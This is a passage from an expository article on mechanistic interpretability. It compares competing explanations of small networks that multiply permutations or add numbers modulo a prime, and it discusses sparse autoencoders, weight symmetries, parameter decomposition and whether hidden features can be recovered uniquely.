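Finding the matrices inside the network wouldn't distinguish the two algorithms either. The nine answers to "does the combined shuffle move a card from here to there?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no, form a 3 × 3 matrix for the combined shuffle. A fixed linear calculation turns it into the triangle's 2 × 2 matrix. A researcher could therefore recover the combined shuffle's matrix from neurons that only test cosets.

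### What each team found

Chughtai and colleagues found that their main S₅ network relied on two representations, the sign representation and the standard representation (the five-card counterpart of the triangle). The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. They also recovered the product's matrices almost exactly from the hidden activations. When they removed the standard representation of the product from those activations, the loss (a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. But they did not explain how one layer of ReLU neurons multiplies matrices.

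Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For over 99% of neurons, they found a subgroup whose cosets accounted for much of the variation in the neuron's response, and most of those neurons' responses barely varied within a coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. They found no sign of matrix look-up or multiplication except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

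Their best evidence against the matrix account came from the output weights. Neurons for the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 81%. The average was close to zero for neurons that shared only the type of subgroup, even though these neurons often used the same representation. An account that groups neurons only by representation doesn't predict this difference.

They also reversed the sign of one input's contribution to the hidden layer, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing both inputs' contributions left it at 100%, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss. The coset account predicts all three results, since a neuron compares two values and only the distance between them should matter.

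These interventions turned out to be weak evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53, and the results followed the same pattern. These networks can't be using the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the only subgroups of the numbers modulo 53 are the whole group and zero by itself. The absolute value helps in the S₅ networks for a more general reason. ReLU(*u*) equals half of *u* plus half of |*u*|, and the *u* parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so using |*u*| alone roughly doubles the useful signal.

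### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues confirmed both teams' observations about individual neurons. Each neuron's weights come from one irreducible representation, and its response to each input is nearly constant on cosets. But neither account determines how the neurons combine. The coset account, for instance, requires two values to cancel when the positions match, but doesn't specify the values or how strongly each neuron should affect each candidate.

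Their own account fills these gaps. On S₃, let *b* and *b′* be corners of the triangle, treated as arrows from its centre, and let *a* be a fixed direction. With *y* as the first shuffle, *x* as the second and ρ for the triangle's matrices, the score of a candidate *z* is

score(*z*) = −Σ [*b* · ρ(*z*)*b′*] × ReLU[*b* · ρ(*x*)*a* − *a* · ρ(*y*)*b′*],

where the sum covers all nine pairs of corners. The ReLU term is the coset neuron described above, because each shuffle just moves corners to other corners. The values 1, 0 and −1 are now the positions of the three corners along the direction *a*, up to scale. The term in the first brackets sets the output weight, which is lowest for candidates that move *b′* to *b*.

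This account also explains why networks in the earlier work by Chughtai and colleagues learned one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues calculated that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common representation and 100 for the other.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. The program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates two numbers for each input: the margin by which the ideal network scores the right answer above the others, and the furthest the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger, the real network must be right. A good explanation should make the proof faster than trying every input, because it shows which calculations are redundant. In the ideal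 network for Wu and colleagues' own explanation, a candidate answer's score depends only on its difference from the right answer, so the margin for one pair of inputs is the margin for all 14,400.

They tested 100 new S₅ networks. Using the coset explanation, they could prove only a minimum accuracy of 0% for every network, although the networks were almost always right. Using the combined explanation, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For most of the others, the proven minimum was still 0%. They inspected these networks and found that many did not fit the explanation, because the direction *a* differed between neurons or some pairs of corners were missing.

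A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because the program has to use the worst case for everything an explanation leaves unspecified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. But the high guarantees are strong evidence for the combined account, and causal tests alone had not provided such strong evidence. The combined account keeps the main observations of both earlier accounts and replaces the unexplained matrix multiplication with comparisons between corners. All 100 networks have the properties that the two earlier teams described, but roughly half still have no complete explanation.

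### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition has produced a similar dispute. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59. Many placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and the researchers identified two ways to add them.

The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1 because 300° + 90° is a full turn plus 30°, the angle for 1. The network has to add the angles using their coordinates, through identities such as cos(*s* + *t*) = cos *s* cos *t* − sin *s* sin *t*, so it must multiply numbers that come from different inputs.

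The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, as does the midpoint of 0 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10, which also add up to 4 modulo 12, lies in the opposite direction, at 8 o'clock. So every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8, and the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. The algorithm works poorly for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross.

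This difference should be visible in the outputs. For a candidate *c*, with *w* as the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor lowers the pizza algorithm's score for the right answer when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured the share of the variation in the right answer's score that was unrelated to this distance. The share was 0.85 in a network with ordinary attention, which suggests a clock, and 0.17 in one with attention fixed at a constant, which suggests a pizza. When they kept one circle at a time in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula explained about 75%.

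Most of this evidence compares different networks, so it doesn't show that two algorithms can describe the same network. When the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention from one training run to the next, the learned algorithm switched sharply from pizza to clock.

Zhong and colleagues found several copies of the pizza algorithm in a single network, on circles with different spacings. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, and three gave 91.4%. Each of these three had a companion circle that placed numbers opposite each other on the first circle close together, and all six circles together gave 100%. The copies compensate for each other's errors, so they are parts of one explanation rather than competing ones. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that some networks might be hybrids, with a clock on some circles and a pizza on others, in which case each description would be true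 of a different part of the network.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found evidence that conflicted with the original explanation of it. If the network adds angles before the hidden layer, the signals entering that layer should form a circle, where all input pairs with the same sum share a point. If it uses midpoints, the signals should fill a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped the neurons by the circle they respond to and analysed each group as a whole. They found a disc, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variation, as in the pizza network. They then trained 703 networks of each type and found that neurons in both types responded most strongly when the two inputs were nearly equal.

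They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. The disc is good evidence against the clock's account of what reaches the hidden layer. It doesn't explain why the two published networks differed so much in their dependence on distance, so the networks may still differ in how they process the midpoints afterwards.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description that covers both clock and pizza networks. It describes both as using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4 is 10. Since 59 is prime, the networks can't use exact remainders. Instead, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to roughly evenly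 spaced candidates, which were about four apart for one group in a pizza network, and combining several groups leaves one answer.

The same two networks can count as having the same algorithm or different ones, depending on how much detail the description includes. Sun and Toneva consider this unavoidable. They use "interpretation" to mean an algorithm at a chosen level of abstraction, because trying to define sameness without choosing a level led to pathological results.

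### Choosing the size of the parts

Researchers also choose an explanation's *granularity*, the size of its parts. For the "Mary and John" task, a researcher could say that the later attention layers copy the right name, or that the name mover heads do. A finer account would list the connections that carry the signal about the repeated name to those heads, and could also name individual neurons or features.

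Two accounts of a network at different levels of detail are compatible when the smaller parts group neatly into the larger ones and the finer account correctly predicts the effect of changing a whole group. For example, replacing an attention head's output is the same as replacing the signal on all of its outgoing connections. An account in terms of connections therefore implies one in terms of heads, but not the reverse.

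The number of explanations therefore depends on how finely the network is divided. Chen and colleagues' circuits for this task differed mainly in their connections, while He and colleagues, who swapped whole heads, were left with a single answer in five models. A behaviour can have one explanation at the level of heads and many at the level of connections, and both counts can be correct.

Conflicts arise when someone treats a result at one level as a claim about another. Suppose one neuron in an MLP block adds 2 to the right answer's score and another subtracts 2. Removing the whole block leaves the score unchanged, but removing either neuron alone changes it by 2, so it would be wrong to conclude from the block's lack of net effect that nothing in it matters.

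A feature is usually a direction that involves many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features, so neither can be formed by grouping the other. An explanation in terms of neurons and one in terms of features may therefore both predict the results of the same interventions without either being a more detailed version of the other.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a common tool for finding features. It is a small extra network that takes a list of activations *x* from the model, converts it into a much longer list *f* in which few entries are active, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. In a typical version,

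*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *c*), and the rebuilt activations are *x̂* = *Df* + *d*.

Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *c* and *d* to reduce

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (sum of the entries of *f*).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second penalises having many active entries. Each entry of *f*, called a latent, has its own direction in the model's activations, given by a column of *D*. Researchers label a latent, for example as "legal language", by looking at the texts that activate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters.

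The researcher chooses how many latents a sparse autoencoder has. If language models had one natural set of features, we might expect a large enough autoencoder to find it, and a larger one should add nothing important. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders find such a set, which would have to be unique, complete and made of features that don't split further.

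They first moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller autoencoder's set of latents was incomplete.

Larger autoencoders had the opposite problem. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents and found that many of these latents were combinations of simpler ones. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the original latents can be split in a meaningful way, but the parts aren't necessarily final, because someone must also choose the size of the second autoencoder.

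Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for natural units by other methods or choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task. The choice affects what an explanation predicts. If a model's answer depends on a single Einstein latent, removing the "Germany" direction should not change the answer, but if Einstein is partly built from "Germany", the same removal should weaken the answer. Autoencoders of the same size can also find different features when they start from different random seeds.

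### When is a different description a different algorithm?

Some differences between algorithms come only from labels. Consider an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
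| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND on one reading and OR on the other. No experiment on the gate can favour either reading, because both predict the same voltages in every case. We can also describe the coset networks in two ways. A candidate is right if it places the first card correctly *and* the second *and* the third, or equivalently, it is wrong if it misplaces the first *or* the second *or* the third.

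The philosopher Oron Shagrir described a harder case in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001). His device has three voltage levels. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise. If only the high level counts as 1, the device computes AND. If the middle level counts as 1 too, it computes OR. The two readings put the boundary between 0 and 1 at different voltages, so swapping 0 and 1 in one reading doesn't produce the other. The neuron h1 in the hand-worked XOR network had the same ambiguity.

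Shagrir argues that which of these the device computes depends on what its states represent in the larger system, such as an animal's visual system, and not just on the device itself. Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Physical Computation* (2015), rejects the appeal to representation and holds that a device's function within a larger mechanism can determine which computation it performs. Joe Dewhurst goes further in *Individuation without Representation* (2018), arguing that the device performs one computation, defined by its physical behaviour, and that AND and OR are two ways of labelling it. Critics reply that this makes computation too dependent on physical detail, because two calculators that use different voltages would not perform the same computation.

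In a neural network, the response of later layers can often show whether to count a value as 0 or 1. If they respond to the step from low to middle but not to the step from middle to high, counting the middle value as 1 better predicts the results of swaps. Interchange interventions ruled out two of the three readings of the XOR network this way. But these tests need limits on what counts as a reading, because Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that, under fairly general assumptions, unrestricted mappings can align almost any algorithm with any network.

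Swaps can't distinguish AND from OR when the two descriptions differ only in which state they call 1. Researchers can agree in advance to treat such descriptions as equivalent, as they might for a rotation of the activation coordinates, as long as the meanings change along with the labels. Suppose high means "permission granted" for both the inputs and the output, and the output is high only if both inputs are. Someone who treats low as 1 can correctly call this an OR gate, because the output is low if either input is low. But anyone who takes "OR gate" to mean that one granted permission is enough will be wrong about what the system does.

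## Do the weights settle which explanation is right?

A researcher with a network's weights can calculate every activation and the result of every intervention, so disputes about what the network computes might seem easy to settle. Many other weight settings compute the same function, but it isn't obvious why they should matter when we know this network's weights.

Equivalent weight settings matter for three reasons. First, someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which setting produced them, so behaviour alone doesn't establish what happens inside. Second, an explanation that changes when we rewrite the weights in an equivalent form is partly about notation. Third, if changing the weights in some direction doesn't affect the output, the computation doesn't depend on that direction, and knowing this may help researchers find better parts for their explanations.

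### Rewriting a network without changing it

The simplest rewriting swaps two neurons in a layer along with all their connections. An explanation that referred to neuron 1 must now refer to neuron 2, but nothing else changes.

Less obviously, rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can also leave its effect on the next layer unchanged. Suppose the neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. An input of 5 gives an activation of 10 and adds 30 to the next layer. With weights of 4 and 1.5, the activation is 20, but the neuron still adds 30. Its outgoing connection is stronger than its incoming one only in the first version, but removing the neuron takes away 30 in both. Rescaling works because doubling a ReLU neuron's input doubles its output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for activation functions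 without this property, such as tanh.

Attention heads allow more freedom. A head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current word and another called a key at each word it might attend to. It attends most to the word with the highest score, which is found by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding the results. A query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) score 3 + 2 = 5. Adding the query's second entry to its first, and subtracting the key's first entry from its second, changes the lists to (3, 2) and (3, −2), but the score is still 9 − 4 = 5. If a researcher deletes the first entry of both lists, however, the score falls to 2 in the original version and to −4 in the rewritten one. So an explanation in terms of single query entries depends on which version the researcher uses, unlike an explanation in terms of the whole head.

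Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that the way a model encodes word positions limits this freedom. If a model adds position information to its input, as GPT-2 does, any invertible matrix can transform a head's queries as long as its inverse transforms the keys. When queries and keys have 64 entries each, that allows 64² = 4,096 independent adjustments. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of entries by an angle that depends on the word's position. The rewriting then has to work for every angle, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. This leaves 64 adjustments, none of which mixes entries from different pairs, so the pairing in a rotary model is not just an arbitrary choice of notation.

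In both kinds of model, the matrices that determine what information a head moves can also change without affecting the output, as long as their product stays the same. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that in models where several heads share one set of keys and values, those heads must also share any rotation of the values.

Other changes to the weights preserve the output only on the data at hand. If two inputs are always equal in the data, incoming weights of 3 and 1 give the same result as 2 and 2, but the results differ when the inputs do. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists such changes, which affect only input directions absent from the data, alongside reordering and rescaling.

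### From the function back to the weights

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed that a ReLU network's function often determines everything about the network except the order and scaling of its neurons. The graph of the network's output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron has a straight crease, whose position gives the neuron's weights up to scale. A deeper neuron's crease bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's crease, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons.

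Their theorem excludes a negligible set of exceptional networks. It also assumes that each crease marks a real change in the function and that the creases of any two connected neurons cross. In experiments on small networks, both trained and untrained, their algorithm recovered first-layer weights very accurately from the outputs alone, but it sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights.

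Later theorems cover more architectures. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied architectures whose layers never get wider. For each one, they constructed a network that computes the same function as another only if the two differ just by reordering and rescaling neurons, again setting aside degenerate cases. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for architectures with no layer narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended it to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer.

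Grillo and Montúfar also calculated how many independent ways the function can change as the weights are adjusted. This number is the parameter count minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters, including the constant added at each neuron, so its function can change in at most 10 independent ways.

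These theorems prove that each architecture has some networks with no further freedom, and that such networks aren't vanishingly rare. They don't show that a particular trained network is one of them. Consider

- h = ReLU(x)
- k = ReLU(−x)
- g = ReLU(k − *w*·h), where *w* is zero or more.

If x is positive, k and g are both 0 whatever the value of *w*. If x is negative, h is 0, so *w* has no effect. The network therefore gives the same output for every input whether *w* is 0.5 or 2. Grigsby and colleagues call such extra freedoms hidden symmetries. They also arise when a neuron never switches on, or when a later layer removes distinctions that earlier layers made. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, hidden symmetries became more likely with depth, and less likely as the layers and the input grew wider together. Removing spare neurons doesn't always eliminate them. Grillo and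 Montúfar constructed networks that keep extra freedom even though no smaller version could compute the same function.

An interchange intervention does reveal *w*. If we run the network on x = 1 but give k its value from x = −1, then g = ReLU(1 − *w*), which is 0.5 if *w* is 0.5 and 0 if *w* is 2. So two networks can give the same output on every input and still respond differently to interventions, and we can predict a particular network's response from its weights.

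Equivalent networks can even have different numbers of layers. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026), one example is

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both sides return x when x is between 0 and 1, 0 when x is below 0, and 1 when x is above 1. The left side computes this with two hidden layers in sequence, and the right side with two neurons side by side. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that, apart from degenerate cases, two ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the rules of a many-valued logic can turn one into the other.

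The weights settle some disputes. Anyone who has them can tell these two networks apart and rule out any explanation that gets the intermediate steps wrong. But in the OR network from the first section, we know every weight, and {A} and {B} still tie on the ordinary faithfulness test. Each describes part of the network correctly and leaves out a different part, and the weights don't determine which part to leave out.

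### Using spare freedom to find better parts

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a network degenerate if many settings of its weights compute the same function. They argue that parameters with no effect make the important structure harder to see, and propose using degeneracy to guide interpretation.

In the hand-worked XOR network, neurons h1 and h3 are always equal, and each has an output weight of 0.5. Changing those weights to 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the output the same on every input. But if we then remove h1, one active input gives only 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.25. The circuit of h2 and h3 therefore fails, which reduces the number of valid circuits from three to two although the full network computes the same function.

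We can avoid this by describing the layer with the average and difference of h1 and h3. The difference is always zero, so we can drop it. That leaves a single counting unit, which, as before, allows only one perfect circuit. Someone who wants to disable the count would still need to know that two neurons carry it.

Bushnaq and colleagues base their measure of degeneracy on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with redundant parameters. Its central quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which describes the region of settings near the trained weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The table shows what a single weight *w* contributes to λ when its best value is 0.

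| Extra loss from *w* | Allowed range when ε = 1 | Allowed range when ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | −1 to 1 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | −1 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 1/4 |
| none | any | any | 0 |

If every parameter either behaves as in the first row or has no effect, λ is half the number of parameters that have an effect, so 2λ gives an effective parameter count.

Bushnaq and colleagues change this measure in two ways to suit explanations. They replace the average loss with how far the outputs move from the original network's outputs on the training data, because networks that make different mistakes can have the same average loss. They also keep the tolerance ε small but positive, instead of taking it to zero, to ignore noise left over from training. A weight whose effect has a tiny *w*² term and a larger *w*⁴ term counts as one parameter at a very strict tolerance and as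 half a parameter at a looser one. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem.

The coefficient measures how much freedom there is, but not where it comes from. The paper identifies three sources: activations that are combinations of one another, as with h1 and h3; the same kind of overlap in how activations affect the output; and ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs. It proposes new coordinates for each layer that remove the first two. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a follow-up, tested this approach. It isolated the relevant features in small networks for modular addition and image classification, but in GPT-2 small and a smaller language model, the new features still interacted densely and were no easier to interpret.

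### Splitting the weights themselves

Several newer methods, known as parameter decomposition, divide a network's weights into parts instead of looking for features in its activations, where uniqueness is also a problem. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) says that the parts must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple.

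Different sets of parts can add up to the same weights. For example, a layer that copies two numbers unchanged could consist of one part that copies the first number and another that copies the second, or of one part that carries their average and another that carries half their difference. On the input (1, 0), the first split uses one part and the second uses both. On (1, 1), the reverse is true. Which split uses fewer parts on average therefore depends on the data, and if these two inputs are equally common, the splits are tied.

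The first method of this kind, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), grew out of the work on degeneracy. It looks for parts of the weights that researchers can remove on some inputs without changing the output, even if they are essential on others. Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* uses much smaller pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. It also trains a helper network to predict which pieces are needed for each input. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) reconstructs gradients instead of the weights.

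In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Under their method, removing the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, must leave the output intact, and training includes a search for the most damaging combinations. Two pieces that cancel each other, like the two neurons in the earlier MLP example, must therefore both count as needed. The requirement doesn't determine which of two redundant pieces is needed. In the OR network, a researcher could count only A as needed and remove B freely, or the reverse.

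The decomposition had about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each word position. The original model's loss was 2.71, and it rose to 2.94 when the researchers kept only the pieces with any predicted importance. In the attention layers, most pieces spread across several heads, so a circuit made of heads would divide the same computation differently from a circuit made of these pieces.

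Bushnaq and colleagues then checked whether runs with different random seeds produced the same pieces. They matched each piece with the most similar one from another run, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The average similarity was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for those they write. Multiplying the two similarities for each pair gives the similarity of the whole pieces, which averaged 0.28. Before training, the three figures were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. The runs therefore agree far more than chance would predict, but they don't converge on one set of pieces.

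Repeatability is also a poor measure of accuracy. Transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate a model's layers, reached a similarity of 0.81 between runs. But replacing all the MLP layers at once with those transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than replacing them with the weight pieces did, for a similar number of active parts. The comparison favours the weight pieces, though, because only they were trained on the model's final output.

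Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be a whole space of equally good splits. The redundancy that lets different circuits compute the same thing could produce such a space. The runs may also disagree because the pieces fit poorly, since they don't fully meet the method's own standard. The gap between the reduced model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, and 25 after 160 steps. Until separate runs pass that test equally well, we can't tell from their differences how many correct splits the model has.

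## Can the features inside a network be recovered uniquely?

When Bushnaq and colleagues divided a network's weights into pieces, the pieces agreed only partly between runs with different random seeds. Sparse autoencoders, which look for features in activations, also give results that vary with the seed. Both methods try to recover hidden variables from measurements that mix them. Statisticians have studied this task for decades and can often tell in advance whether it has a unique answer.

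### Two hidden variables and a rotation

Suppose two hidden variables, *s*₁ and *s*₂, are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability density of a pair is proportional to exp(−(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of many samples is a round cloud with no preferred directions. Now measure the same cloud along axes turned by 45°:

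*u* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2.

Rotating a pair of independent standard Gaussian variables gives another pair of independent standard Gaussians. Someone who sees only the data can't tell which pair generated it, however many samples they collect. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this problem to classical factor analysis, where it is called factor rotation.

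The problem disappears if each variable is a coin toss recorded as 1 or −1. The samples then fall on the four corners of a square. Along the turned axes, *v* is 0 when *u* is √2, but √2 or −√2 when *u* is 0. So *u* and *v* aren't independent, and anyone looking for independent variables can reject them.

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference. It assumes that the data are *x* = *As*, where the matrix *A* mixes independent hidden variables. *σ-PCA* (2023) notes that recovery works if at most one of these variables is Gaussian. Because sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, ICA searches for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. It works well for sparse variables, which are zero most of the time. If only one variable is active at a time, the samples form a cross whose arms are the original axes.

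### What "up to permutation and scaling" means

The square of coin tosses looks the same after a quarter turn, so we can't tell from the data which variable came first or which side of each coin counts as 1. We can't determine the scale either, because doubling *s*₁ and halving the first column of *A* leaves *x* unchanged. Researchers therefore say that ICA recovers the variables up to permutation and scaling.

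Suppose one of the hidden variables is politeness. The method may return it as component 7, in arbitrary units, with rude text scoring positive. A text with zero politeness still scores zero, and a text twice as polite as another still has twice the score. But a 3 on this component can't be compared with a 3 on another, and a person still has to discover that component 7 concerns politeness. The guarantee does ensure that no component mixes politeness with another variable, such as formality. A weaker guarantee, recovery up to a linear transformation, allows any such mixture.

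### Nonlinear mixtures

Assuming that the features are independent is not enough to recover them uniquely if the mixing can be nonlinear. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. That percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and together with height it determines the weight. We could instead keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. This gives a second pair of independent variables that accounts for the same data perfectly.

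Georges Darmois published this construction in the 1950s. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999, and Locatello and colleagues gave a version for modern representation learning in 2019. The first variable can be any smooth mixture of height and weight, so there are infinitely many solutions. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because a nonlinear function can give each variable any distribution.

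Hyvärinen and colleagues review ways to make recovery possible, including the use of auxiliary information such as the time of each sample or the group it came from. If we know each person's country, we can require the hidden variables to be independent within every country. A percentile calculated from the whole population usually won't meet that requirement. In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues proved a recovery result for hidden variables whose distributions change enough between known groups. Even then, we can usually recover only some function of each variable. In the simplest models that function is the square, so the square of a politeness variable would show how far a text is from neutral but not whether it is polite or rude.

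Sparsity can also help. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that hidden variables can be recovered when the pattern of which variables affect which measurements is sparse enough. Interventions are a third source of information. Causal representation learning studies hidden variables that may affect one another, so it can't rely on independence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the field's guarantees typically require data from several interventions on the hidden variables.

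### What a network's outputs determine

A language model turns a text *x* into a list of activations *h*(*x*), and its last step multiplies them by a matrix *U* to score each possible next word. We can apply any invertible matrix to *h* and its inverse to *U* without changing the scores, as with an attention head's queries and keys. The outputs can therefore determine *h* at best up to a linear transformation. In 2021, Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved that they do determine it to that extent for a broad class of models, provided that the outputs vary enough.

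That proviso matters for language models. *All or None* (2024) describes pairs of models that predict every next word with the same probabilities, although no linear transformation relates their representations of the text. Analogies between words are often illustrated as parallelograms among representations, and a parallelogram in one model can be distorted in the other. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, some linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none, so a researcher who finds such a property in one of these models can expect it in the rest.

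In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when a trained classifier recovers the hidden variables behind its data. Let *n*′ be the number of independent combinations of these variables that affect the labels. If the representation has at least *n*′ dimensions, then at the optimum the part the classifier uses for its answer is a linear function of the hidden variables. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In a simulation with *n*′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder fitted the labels better than a linear one at 2, 4 and 6 dimensions, and both were nearly perfect at 8 or more.

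They then add assumptions that rule out linear mixing as well. If the hidden variables are never negative, there are exactly as many neurons as variables, activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations, then each neuron carries one variable. For two independent exponential variables with a mean of 1, a neuron that carries *z*₁ has an average squared activation of 2, while one that carries (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 has the same variance but an average squared activation of 3. Training therefore favours the unmixed neuron over the sum, and subtracting one variable from the other would produce negative activations.

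### When can a sparse autoencoder succeed?

Many researchers believe that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, a condition called superposition. If so, a sparse autoencoder has to recover more feature directions than there are dimensions. For example, a plane could contain the three feature directions *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (1, 1). If only one feature is active at a time, every activation has a unique explanation. If two can be active, the activation (2, 1) could be 2*d*₁ + *d*₂ or *d*₁ + *d*₃.

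The general condition uses a dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the rule that a description with at most *m* active features is unique if the spark exceeds 2*m*. If two such descriptions produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2*m* directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark exceeds 2*m*. In the example the spark is 3, so uniqueness holds for one active feature but not for two. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable, so nobody can check the condition directly for a real autoencoder.

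This rule assumes that the dictionary is already known, and learning it as well requires further conditions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two autoencoders will nearly agree if both reconstruct the activations accurately, features that occur together point in nearly perpendicular directions, and the data contain varied combinations of features, which means that no two features may always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise states that reconstruction in general can't separate two features that always co-occur. Other theorems have stricter conditions, such as one cited in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) that requires extreme sparsity and features whose directions never point even partly the same way.

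### Training the same autoencoder twice

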